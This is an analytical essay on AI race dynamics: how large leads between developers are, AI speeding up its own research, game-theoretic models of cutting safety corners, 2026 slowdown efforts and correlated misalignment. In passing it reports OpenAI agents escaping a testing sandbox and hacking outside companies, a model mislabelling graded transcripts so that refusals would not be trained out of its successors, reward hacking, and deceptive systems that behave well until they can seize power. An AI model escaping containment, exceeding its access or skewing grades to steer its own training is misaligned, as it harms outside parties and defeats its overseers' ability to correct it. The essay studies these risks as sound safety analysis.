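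Economists who study conflict often model each side's chance of winning as a function of relative strength. In the simplest version, that chance equals the side's share of the total strength. A leader 1.4 times as strong as its rival has a 58% chance of winning (1.4 divided by 2.4), and one three times as strong has a 75% chance. The leader's chances are higher in contests where small advantages count for more. For example, raising both strengths to the third power before calculating the shares gives 73% and 96%.

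The ratio depends on the lag and on how fast capability is growing. If some measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, then:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

One such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The table applies that rate and two faster ones to several lags.

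| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 7 weeks (1.6 months) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8 | 64 |

A typical model has held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about seven weeks. At the current rate of progress, if the leader's model can do tasks that take a person 27 hours, a follower seven weeks behind can do tasks that take about 20 hours. If task length instead doubled every month, the same seven-week lag would leave the follower much weaker relative to the leader, able to do tasks of only nine hours.

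These ratios are less uncertain than the horizons behind them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A systematic error in those human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A change of that size would leave the seven-week ratio between 1.3 and 1.4. The estimated doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

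However, a time horizon measures how long a task a system can finish, and a horizon 1.4 times as long does not make a system 1.4 times as likely to win a conflict. One missing skill could ruin a plan even for a system with a far longer horizon. A small advantage could also be enough to win if it lets the leader find a single break-in route that the follower can't find. The number of copies a system can run, and the money and computers it can access, may matter more than either system's horizon.

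The tasks are also skewed towards work that is easy to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning an attack on a well-defended rival presumably takes a lot of judgement, and the planner gets few chances to check its work.

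Horizons are also much shorter in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work shortened every developer's horizon by the same factor, the ratio between leader and follower would not change. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, so a given lag may produce a smaller practical gap than the table suggests.

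### Acceleration at Anthropic

Whether the right-hand columns of that table will apply depends on whether AI speeds up its own development. The best evidence on this comes from METR, which spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic reviewing internal benchmark results, computing use and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR relied publicly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

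The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Neither explanation requires Anthropic to be pulling away from its rivals, and the public scores from November don't show it doing so.

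Public scores might miss this acceleration, however. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. The faster trend becomes clear only when models that Anthropic has kept internal are included. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

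As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training and on the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Discovering better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. The requirement keeps rising as the easy ideas run out, so Cotra puts the present figure at around ten. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelve.

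Cotra describes a tenfold increase as giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes for everyone else, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it through any amount of hiring. If she is right, a rival can't make up for a weaker research system by recruiting. It has to build or obtain a system about as good, and until it does, the leader moves faster.

The acceleration also surprised professional AI forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI systems will be so good at research that a company would rather keep them than the world's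 best human researchers.

At twice the old pace, a seven-week lag is equivalent to fourteen weeks of progress at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, it would be equivalent to seventy weeks, or about sixteen months. A one-month doubling time would require progress 3.6 times as fast as METR's current trend, which already includes any acceleration so far. Cotra's simplest extrapolation predicts much faster progress than that, with superintelligence within a year. It assumes that each improvement in AI research keeps producing the next one, which a single year of partly redacted data can't establish.

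### Whether gradual progress can still produce a decisive advantage

Gradual progress might still let one project dominate if capability gaps widen while lags stay the same. Kokotajlo argued this in 2019, using a thirty-year lead in the industrial era as his benchmark. For a seven-week lead to be worth as much, change would have to be more than 200 times as fast as in the industrial era, twice the highest speed he considered. METR's doubling compares AI progress now with AI progress two years ago, not with industrial-era change.

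A leader could also try to lengthen its lead. In the simple model that Kokotajlo (2019) used, the leading project keeps its own innovations secret while still learning from everyone else's. Suppose the world makes 100 useful discoveries a year, ten of them by the leader. After three years the leader has thirty discoveries that nobody else has, which the others, at ninety a year, would take four months to make.

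A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo decided that it had a serious flaw. If everybody's research becomes ten times faster, the others make 900 discoveries a year and can catch up on the leader's thirty secret discoveries in twelve days. The leader also works ten times faster and has 130 secret discoveries after another year, but these amount to a lead of less than two months. The lead has shrunk in time even though it has grown in number of discoveries. A project that contributes only a small part of overall progress would find it very hard just to keep a three-year lead through a period like this.

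He still thought that gradual progress could lead to a decisive advantage, but he no longer thought his original argument supported that claim. He concluded that the more widely progress is spread, the more strongly a general speed-up works against the leader. When readers asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he conceded that it might. Part of his original argument would then hold, because an advantage in weapons or hacking comes from one side being able to do something the other can't, even if the other will soon learn how.

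The flaw depends on everyone speeding up on the same date. If AI systems do the research, each developer may speed up only when it has a good enough system of its own. Suppose research becomes ten times faster for whoever reaches a certain level, and the follower reaches it four months after the leader. During those four months the leader makes about 33 discoveries of its own, instead of about three at the old rate. The lag stays at four months, rather than shrinking as it would if both had sped up together, and the follower has ten times as many discoveries to catch up on.

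AI developers now face a mix of these situations. They use their own unreleased models for research, which makes part of the speed-up private, but they also sell models that rivals can use for the same purpose. Anthropic seems to consider some of what it knows worth keeping from rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

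If progress depends mainly on chips, the project with the most of them could pull ahead for as long as its money lasts, even if its ideas quickly spread to rivals. The followers could offset this advantage by forming a coalition. In the simplest model of conflict, a leader 1.4 times as strong as each of two followers would win 58% of the time against either one, but only 41% against both together. A leader three times as strong as each would still win 60% of the time against the pair. The followers would also have to find each other, agree on a plan and act on it within the few weeks that separate them from the leader.

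## How a close race affects the safety of each system

Developers influence how likely their systems are to be misaligned, although the models of attack and defence take each system's goals as given. In a close race, developers have a reason to do less safety work, because extra work can lose them first place. Suppose a company is six weeks ahead when its testers find signs that its new model hides its mistakes. If finding the cause and retraining the model would take three months, the company has a strong reason to decide that the signs are harmless.

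*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a framework from Carlsmith to explain how racing makes AI development more dangerous. A developer's safety range is the most capable system it could build safely, and its capability frontier is the most capable one it has built. The danger begins when the frontier passes the range. Racing advances the frontier faster, so researchers have less time to study each generation of models. It also draws people and computing power away from safety research, so the range grows more slowly. When the frontier is about to pass the range, the developer has to hold back, which is hardest when a rival is close behind.

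### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a simple game. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

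Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the follower has to choose a safety level below *s* − gap, so winning is worth at most *s* − gap to the follower. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). It stays out of the race as long as:

*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − gap

This simplifies to:

*s* ≤ gap ÷ *e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by the enmity, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

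With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety of 0.3, the follower could win with a safety just under 0.2. The follower would compete, because that would be worth almost 0.2 to it, compared with 0.15 for staying out. With a gap of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

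The gap is measured in units of capability, and one unit is the amount a team gains by dropping every precaution. If dropping them all would save a developer ten months, a gap of 0.1 is a one-month lead. A seven-week lead would allow a safety level of only about 0.3, and the leader would need a five-month lead for complete safety.

In this model, two exactly matched teams take no precautions, and disaster is certain. This result comes from the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In a real race, luck matters too, so skipping one more precaution improves a developer's odds only a little.

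In another respect the model is too optimistic, because it includes only the first system. The leader accepts a safety of 0.2 because the follower is ready to build its own system at 0.1. If the follower still finishes a few weeks later, people face a second system that is even less likely to be safe.

### More teams and more information

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two teams are likely to be closer together. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The table shows the chance of disaster in this case, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

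| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. Once they know their own, learning the others' helps only in some cases. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, while teams that know everyone's take risks when the top two are close.

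When capability matters more, adding teams can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether they know each other's capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, two teams have a 10% chance of disaster when they know each other's capability and a 3% chance when each knows only its own. With five teams, the first figure rises to 22%, but the second falls to about 1% because the winner is unlikely to be weak.

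Today's developers are closest to the case where everyone's capability is known. They can use public indexes to see how near their rivals are, although unreleased AI systems leave some doubt. Under this model of the race, the indexes make a close race more dangerous than it would be if nobody could measure the gap.

### When a close race is safer

A race can also become safer when the follower catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that keep learning about a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In one example, deploying the most powerful version carries an 11% risk of disaster, and deploying the weaker version carries a 1% risk.

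A state that is behind can match the leader's weaker version only by deploying the best it has, at a risk of 11%. It will take that risk if it badly wants to avoid losing and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance. Once it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful at a risk of 1%, so the danger falls. Whether a gap or a tie is more dangerous depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the follower's technology. If the product is high, the gap is more dangerous. If it is moderate, the follower waits until it has caught up, and the tie is more dangerous. If it is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe.

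The follower behaves differently in this model because it can win from behind, whereas in the earlier model the higher score always wins. Chinese developers could be an example of a capable follower tempted to gamble, since they are a few months behind and their country has a tense relationship with the United States. The three leading American companies are closer to a tie. But nobody has measured enmity for either group, so we can't use the model to determine which gap is more dangerous.

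*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows how safety research could backfire. In an example with low enmity, if each use carries a risk above about 20%, both states hold back from using their most powerful versions, at least until the follower catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, they always use them. Reducing the risk per use from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the total risk.

### Whether rivals can hold back together

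Developers who can watch each other and react can also slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research.

When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is intermediate, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and when it is high, racing is no longer stable. A firm that pauses when the risk is high leaves its rival as the sole leader, and the rival then has its own reason to stop. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 4% a year, safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, and getting ahead of safety research carries a constant risk of disaster. Pacing is then worth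 more to both firms once that risk exceeds about 2% a year. Even so, they may not pace, because each might still gain by breaking away.

Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information can increase the danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so seeing a close rival only tempts them to cut corners. Firms that can react to each other also use the information to check whether the other has kept its side of the bargain.

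*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also shows how self-interest can lead to restraint. It assigns a payoff of 1 to winning safely and 1 − *W* to losing safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 0.2, losing to a careful rival is worth 0.8. Winning a reckless race with a 70% chance of safety is worth only 0.7, so a player whose rival has stopped should stop too. If the rival is racing, losing is worth much less, and racing can be the better choice.

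*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, in a UChicago Harris article (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. According to the same article, a firm's credible commitment to go slower should lead its rivals to slow down too.

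How much one firm's restraint would achieve is another matter. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on it. Three equally matched labs develop AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A month's delay gives safety research more time, but a lab that delays alone is less likely to win the commercial prize. Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it:

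(labs × monthly discount rate) + (value of a month's head start × number of rivals × prize's share of the total value)

With three labs, this is (3 × 0.25%) + (7.5% × 2 × 0.5), or about 8.3%. A common rule for all the labs would require only 0.25%, because it is based on the whole hazard and leaves each lab's chance of the prize unchanged. If another month would reduce the hazard by 5%, the labs would take the extra month under a common rule but not if each decided separately.

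| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, if one of the three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule without the others being required to, the others would slow somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That reduction is 27% of the one the common rule achieves, so one lab's restraint is far from enough to replace an agreement.

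The 75% risk for three racing labs is an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The common rule still cuts the risk to 4% if the starting figure is 25%, so its benefit doesn't depend on assuming a high risk. The calculation also provides little information about the advantage of a short lead. A seven-week head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by only about 13%, yet the labs race hard because each bears only a third of the danger its speed adds.

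A Lawfare article argues that winning the AI race may be worth less than people think, because AI knowledge leaks quickly and the competition has no end point. If so, developers have less reason to race. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. But developers act on what they believe winning is worth, and a company that expects AI to automate its own research may see a small lead as very valuable.

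### How people behave in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of these ideas on 338 people playing a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice also raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. After five rounds, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending each round.

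The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The positive findings come from analyses they had not planned. The clearest is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had chosen it, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis.

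The effect named in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often, but whether this was statistically significant depended on which other factors the analysis included. All players also faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show that they would have chosen more safely without a rival. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a misaligned system could harm everyone.

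### What competition can do for safety

A company with a long lead could develop its systems in private for years, but close competitors have to release theirs to win customers, and millions of users may find faults that a testing team missed. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either release an AI system now, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and learn less.

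Competition can push the firms to release too early, especially if being first is worth a lot. It can also delay release, because each firm may wait to learn from the other's release. Firms are more likely to wait when the systems are more likely to be unsafe, and above some level of risk neither firm releases.

However, Choi and colleagues assume that releasing an unsafe system reveals that it is unsafe, and that the firm can then withdraw it. This is reasonable for many ordinary faults, but it may fail for a misaligned system that behaves well until it can seize power, or one that has already copied itself elsewhere. Some dangerous behaviour also appears before release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside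 companies.

Close rivals can also copy one another's safety methods. Because their systems are similar, a technique that exposes deception in one company's model has a good chance of working on another's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so his description is a statement of the company's aim, not evidence that the strategy has made rivals safer.

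Better safety methods may also encourage developers to go faster. When Gan made safety research more productive, the racing labs sped up, which cancelled between a quarter and a third of the benefit. Most of the gain remained, which favours sharing methods. But developers who rely on the same method may all miss the same fault, and this matters when several systems arrive together.

### The attempts to slow down in 2026

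In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The race models would lead us to expect this, because a company that pauses alone bears the whole commercial cost and removes only part of the danger. But a company can drop a promise without doing less safety work, and no public figures show whether Anthropic's safety effort fell.

Companies sometimes stop on their own. After the July break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its model training, Axios reported. Fortune reported a second pause in September, after another escape. A close race evidently doesn't rule out short pauses after a visible failure, but it is less clear that a company would stop for months because of a danger that hasn't yet caused harm.

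A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, AI company employees published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz) stresses that the letter asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not call for a slowdown at that point. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, but it does not measure how much safety work they give up because of it.

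Calls for an actual slowdown followed in September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged all frontier labs to agree on a common pace. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower capability progress so that work on the risks could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

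Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Gan, the accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race. Even if every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, faster development would offset part of the benefit, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

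Amodei made a more specific proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on the next one. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

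These figures may also explain why Anthropic chose the shorter wait. If it waited alone, a 37-day delay would be shorter than the seven weeks a typical model has held first place, while a 126-day delay would be longer than any model between GPT-4 and June 2026 held it. Anthropic may have had other reasons, but it could wait 14 days without giving up much of its position.

Olle Häggström, who had already argued for stopping altogether, found Amodei's offer to slow down far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he now thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 85. The disagreement is partly about how close the danger is. A few months could be valuable if researchers nearly know how to align very capable systems, but would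 make little difference if they need many years.

### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal in the United States. Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause like the one Anthropic had raised. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the public statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs also cited the July letter as an early sign of coordination.

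The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, which in Gan's model achieves only about a quarter as much as a common rule. The suit shows that talking openly about a joint slowdown carries a legal risk, which could discourage the companies even if they win. It isn't evidence that they agreed on anything or that any of them has slowed down. US competition authorities already weigh the benefits and harms of some joint research and technical standards, so safety standards might be easier to defend than an agreement on prices.

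The companies could avoid much of the problem if the government set the pace of development. Amodei had asked the government to mediate the discussions or at least make them possible. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for regulation. If a law required every developer to wait 60 days, they wouldn't need a private agreement, and none would fall behind an American rival by complying.

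An American law slowing AI development would not bind Chinese developers. If the best of them are four to nine months behind, a slowdown that binds only American companies could use up the American lead in less than a year. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first.

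## Whether the systems would go wrong separately or together

A close race may make every developer less careful without making their systems fail together. One company's safety work could succeed where another's fails, or all the companies could rely on a method with the same hidden flaw. A tendency to fail together because of shared causes is called correlated misalignment. Systems that fail together could still pursue different goals. Two companies using the same flawed method might produce one system that tries to maximise its owner's revenue and another that tries to control as many computers as it can.

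### Three systems with a 30% risk each

Suppose three companies each build a very capable system, and each system has a 30% chance of being misaligned. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three systems are aligned is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, which leaves a 65.7% chance that at least one is misaligned. The chance that all three are misaligned is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the outcomes are fully correlated, there is a 30% chance that all three are misaligned and a 70% chance that all three are aligned.

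The outcomes are probably partly correlated. The middle column of the table assumes an even chance that they are independent or fully correlated, so each of its figures is the average of the other two in its row.

| | Independent | Half-and-half mixture | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one misaligned | 65.7% | 47.9% | 30% |
| At least two misaligned | 21.6% | 25.8% | 30% |
| At least one aligned | 97.3% | 83.7% | 70% |
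| Some aligned and some misaligned | 63% | 31.5% | 0% |

The average number of misaligned systems is 0.9 in every column, so correlation only changes how often the systems fail together. Between independence and full correlation, the chance that exactly one system fails drops from 44% to zero, while the chance that all three fail rises from 2.7% to 30%. People are therefore better off with correlated systems if one misaligned system is enough to ruin everything, but with independent systems if one aligned system is enough to protect them.

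The 30% is only illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure. If each system had a 10% risk, the chance of a total failure would be 0.1% under independence and 10% under full correlation. Full correlation would then make a total failure a hundred times more likely, compared with about eleven times at 30%. The safer each system is on its own, the more the chance of a total failure depends on what the systems have in common.

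A common cause can produce this kind of correlation without making the outcomes identical. Suppose all three companies rely on the same safety method, which has a one-in-four chance of being unsound. Each system has a 90% chance of being misaligned if the method is unsound and a 10% chance if it is sound, so each system's overall chance is still 30%. The chance that all three are misaligned is 18%. If investigators find that one system is misaligned, the chance that the method is unsound rises to 75%, and the chance that each other system is misaligned rises from 30% to 70%. They would have good reason to halt all three projects after examining only one.

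### What the developers have in common

Frontier developers train their models on much the same web pages, books and code. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, a 2026 conference paper, covers models ranging from small classifiers to large language models. In many of the experiments, models with more overlap in their training data or tasks had more similar internal representations, meaning that they sorted the world into similar concepts. Such models may misunderstand an instruction in the same way, but they don't necessarily have the same aims.

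Developers also reward their models for similar things. In an early case, OpenAI rewarded a game-playing system for the points it scored in a boat race, and the system learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing. Another developer using that scoring rule could easily have got the same result. Companies now reward models for writing programs that pass a set of tests, so several companies could independently teach their models to cheat on tests.

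AI systems are a newer shared cause, because companies use them to write research code and to grade other models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested whether models grade honestly when the grades affect future training. They showed each model a transcript in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that AI had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the prompt said the opposite label would have that effect, the error rate fell to 3%.

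A grader like this could pass its preferences on to its successors. Within one company, that would make each generation more like the last. It would make rival companies' systems more alike only if the companies used the same grader or their graders had the same preferences. A stricter definition of compliance brought the error rate down to 23% or less for every Claude model, although several of them then often declined to give a label.

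### Hubinger's case for similar systems

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that advanced AI systems would probably be much alike, and that either all would be aligned or all would be misaligned to about the same degree. He expected most organisations to use copies of an existing system, because training one costs far more than running it. Those that trained their own would copy whatever method worked first, because a failed training run is very expensive. Developers would then use their first advanced systems to help build the next ones, which would tend to be aligned or misaligned in the same way. By the time smaller and more reckless groups could build such a system, the frontier would be so far ahead that theirs wouldn't be very dangerous.

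A bank and a hospital might use the same model because copying one costs little. That doesn't explain why three companies that each train their own model would get the same result, so for them the argument depends on the companies imitating one another. There is some historical support for this. One reader pointed out that rival powers have usually fought with similar ships and aircraft, perhaps because they soon abandon a clearly inferior design. AI developers also learn quickly from one another's papers and former employees.

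But another reader thought that developers will try many different approaches as long as nobody knows how to align a very capable system, and will copy one another only after one approach succeeds. A worse possibility is that they converge on a method that only seems to have succeeded. If that method produces systems that are merely good at looking aligned, every company that copies it will build systems with the same flaw.

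The argument about successors also works differently in a close race. If Anthropic uses Claude to build the next Claude and Google uses Gemini to build the next Gemini, each company's systems will resemble their predecessors. Any difference between the two companies' systems could then persist for several generations.

The main objection in the discussion was that similar algorithms need not lead to similar alignment. One commenter expected developers to use similar algorithms but different data for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to its work. He thought alignment would depend heavily on that data, though he still expected most systems to be about equally aligned because people would work to make them so. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning mostly changes which task it does and leaves its underlying goal alone. Differences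 in fine-tuning might therefore prevent a shared failure if the commenter is right, but not if Hubinger is.

The same commenter asked why misaligned systems should have similar goals. Hubinger had suggested that a deceptive system's replacement would probably be deceptive too, with similar goals, which is a stronger claim than that both would be misaligned. Successfully aligned systems should resemble one another because their developers are aiming for roughly the same thing, while misaligned systems could end up with many different goals. Training makes some of those goals more likely than others, though, so a simple goal that reliably earns a high score, such as the score itself, might emerge in several companies' systems.

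### What could make them differ

Developers' goals for their models differ somewhat. Anthropic trains Claude on a published constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. According to Lynch and colleagues, Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini. The two published documents agree on many cases. Under both, a model that discovers its user is committing fraud should decline to help and should not intervene on its own. But the constitution says Claude can be a conscientious objector, while the Model Spec forbids models to pursue additional goals of their own, including whistleblowing. A model that took the constitution too far would therefore fail differently from one that took the Model Spec too far.

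Companies also use different examples, graders and rewards in the training that follows the initial training on text. These choices can produce large differences between models even within one company, as the tests below show. Two runs with the same recipe can also produce models that respond differently to later training, because developers start each run from random numbers and feed in the text in a random order.

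These differences probably rule out full correlation, but they don't make the systems independent. Three companies might write different constitutions and then use the same unsound method to teach them to their models.

### Models make the same mistakes

Wrong answers are easier to compare than goals. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines two sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models on 14,042 questions and the other from 349 models on 12,032 questions. When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the larger group, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

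Models from different companies still tended to make the same mistakes. For the group of 71, the researchers' statistical model implies that a typical pair from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions both got wrong. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to nearly 74%. Frontier models are all highly accurate, so relying on them to make different mistakes is risky.

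Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look more similar than they are. The corrected measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

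Suppose each question has four options, and two models each put a 70% probability on the correct one. If they were otherwise unrelated, they would agree 52% of the time. If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is the extra agreement (0.24) divided by the most extra agreement possible (0.48), or 0.5. Across more than 100 open-weight models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable models were, the more similar they were to comparably capable models from other developers.

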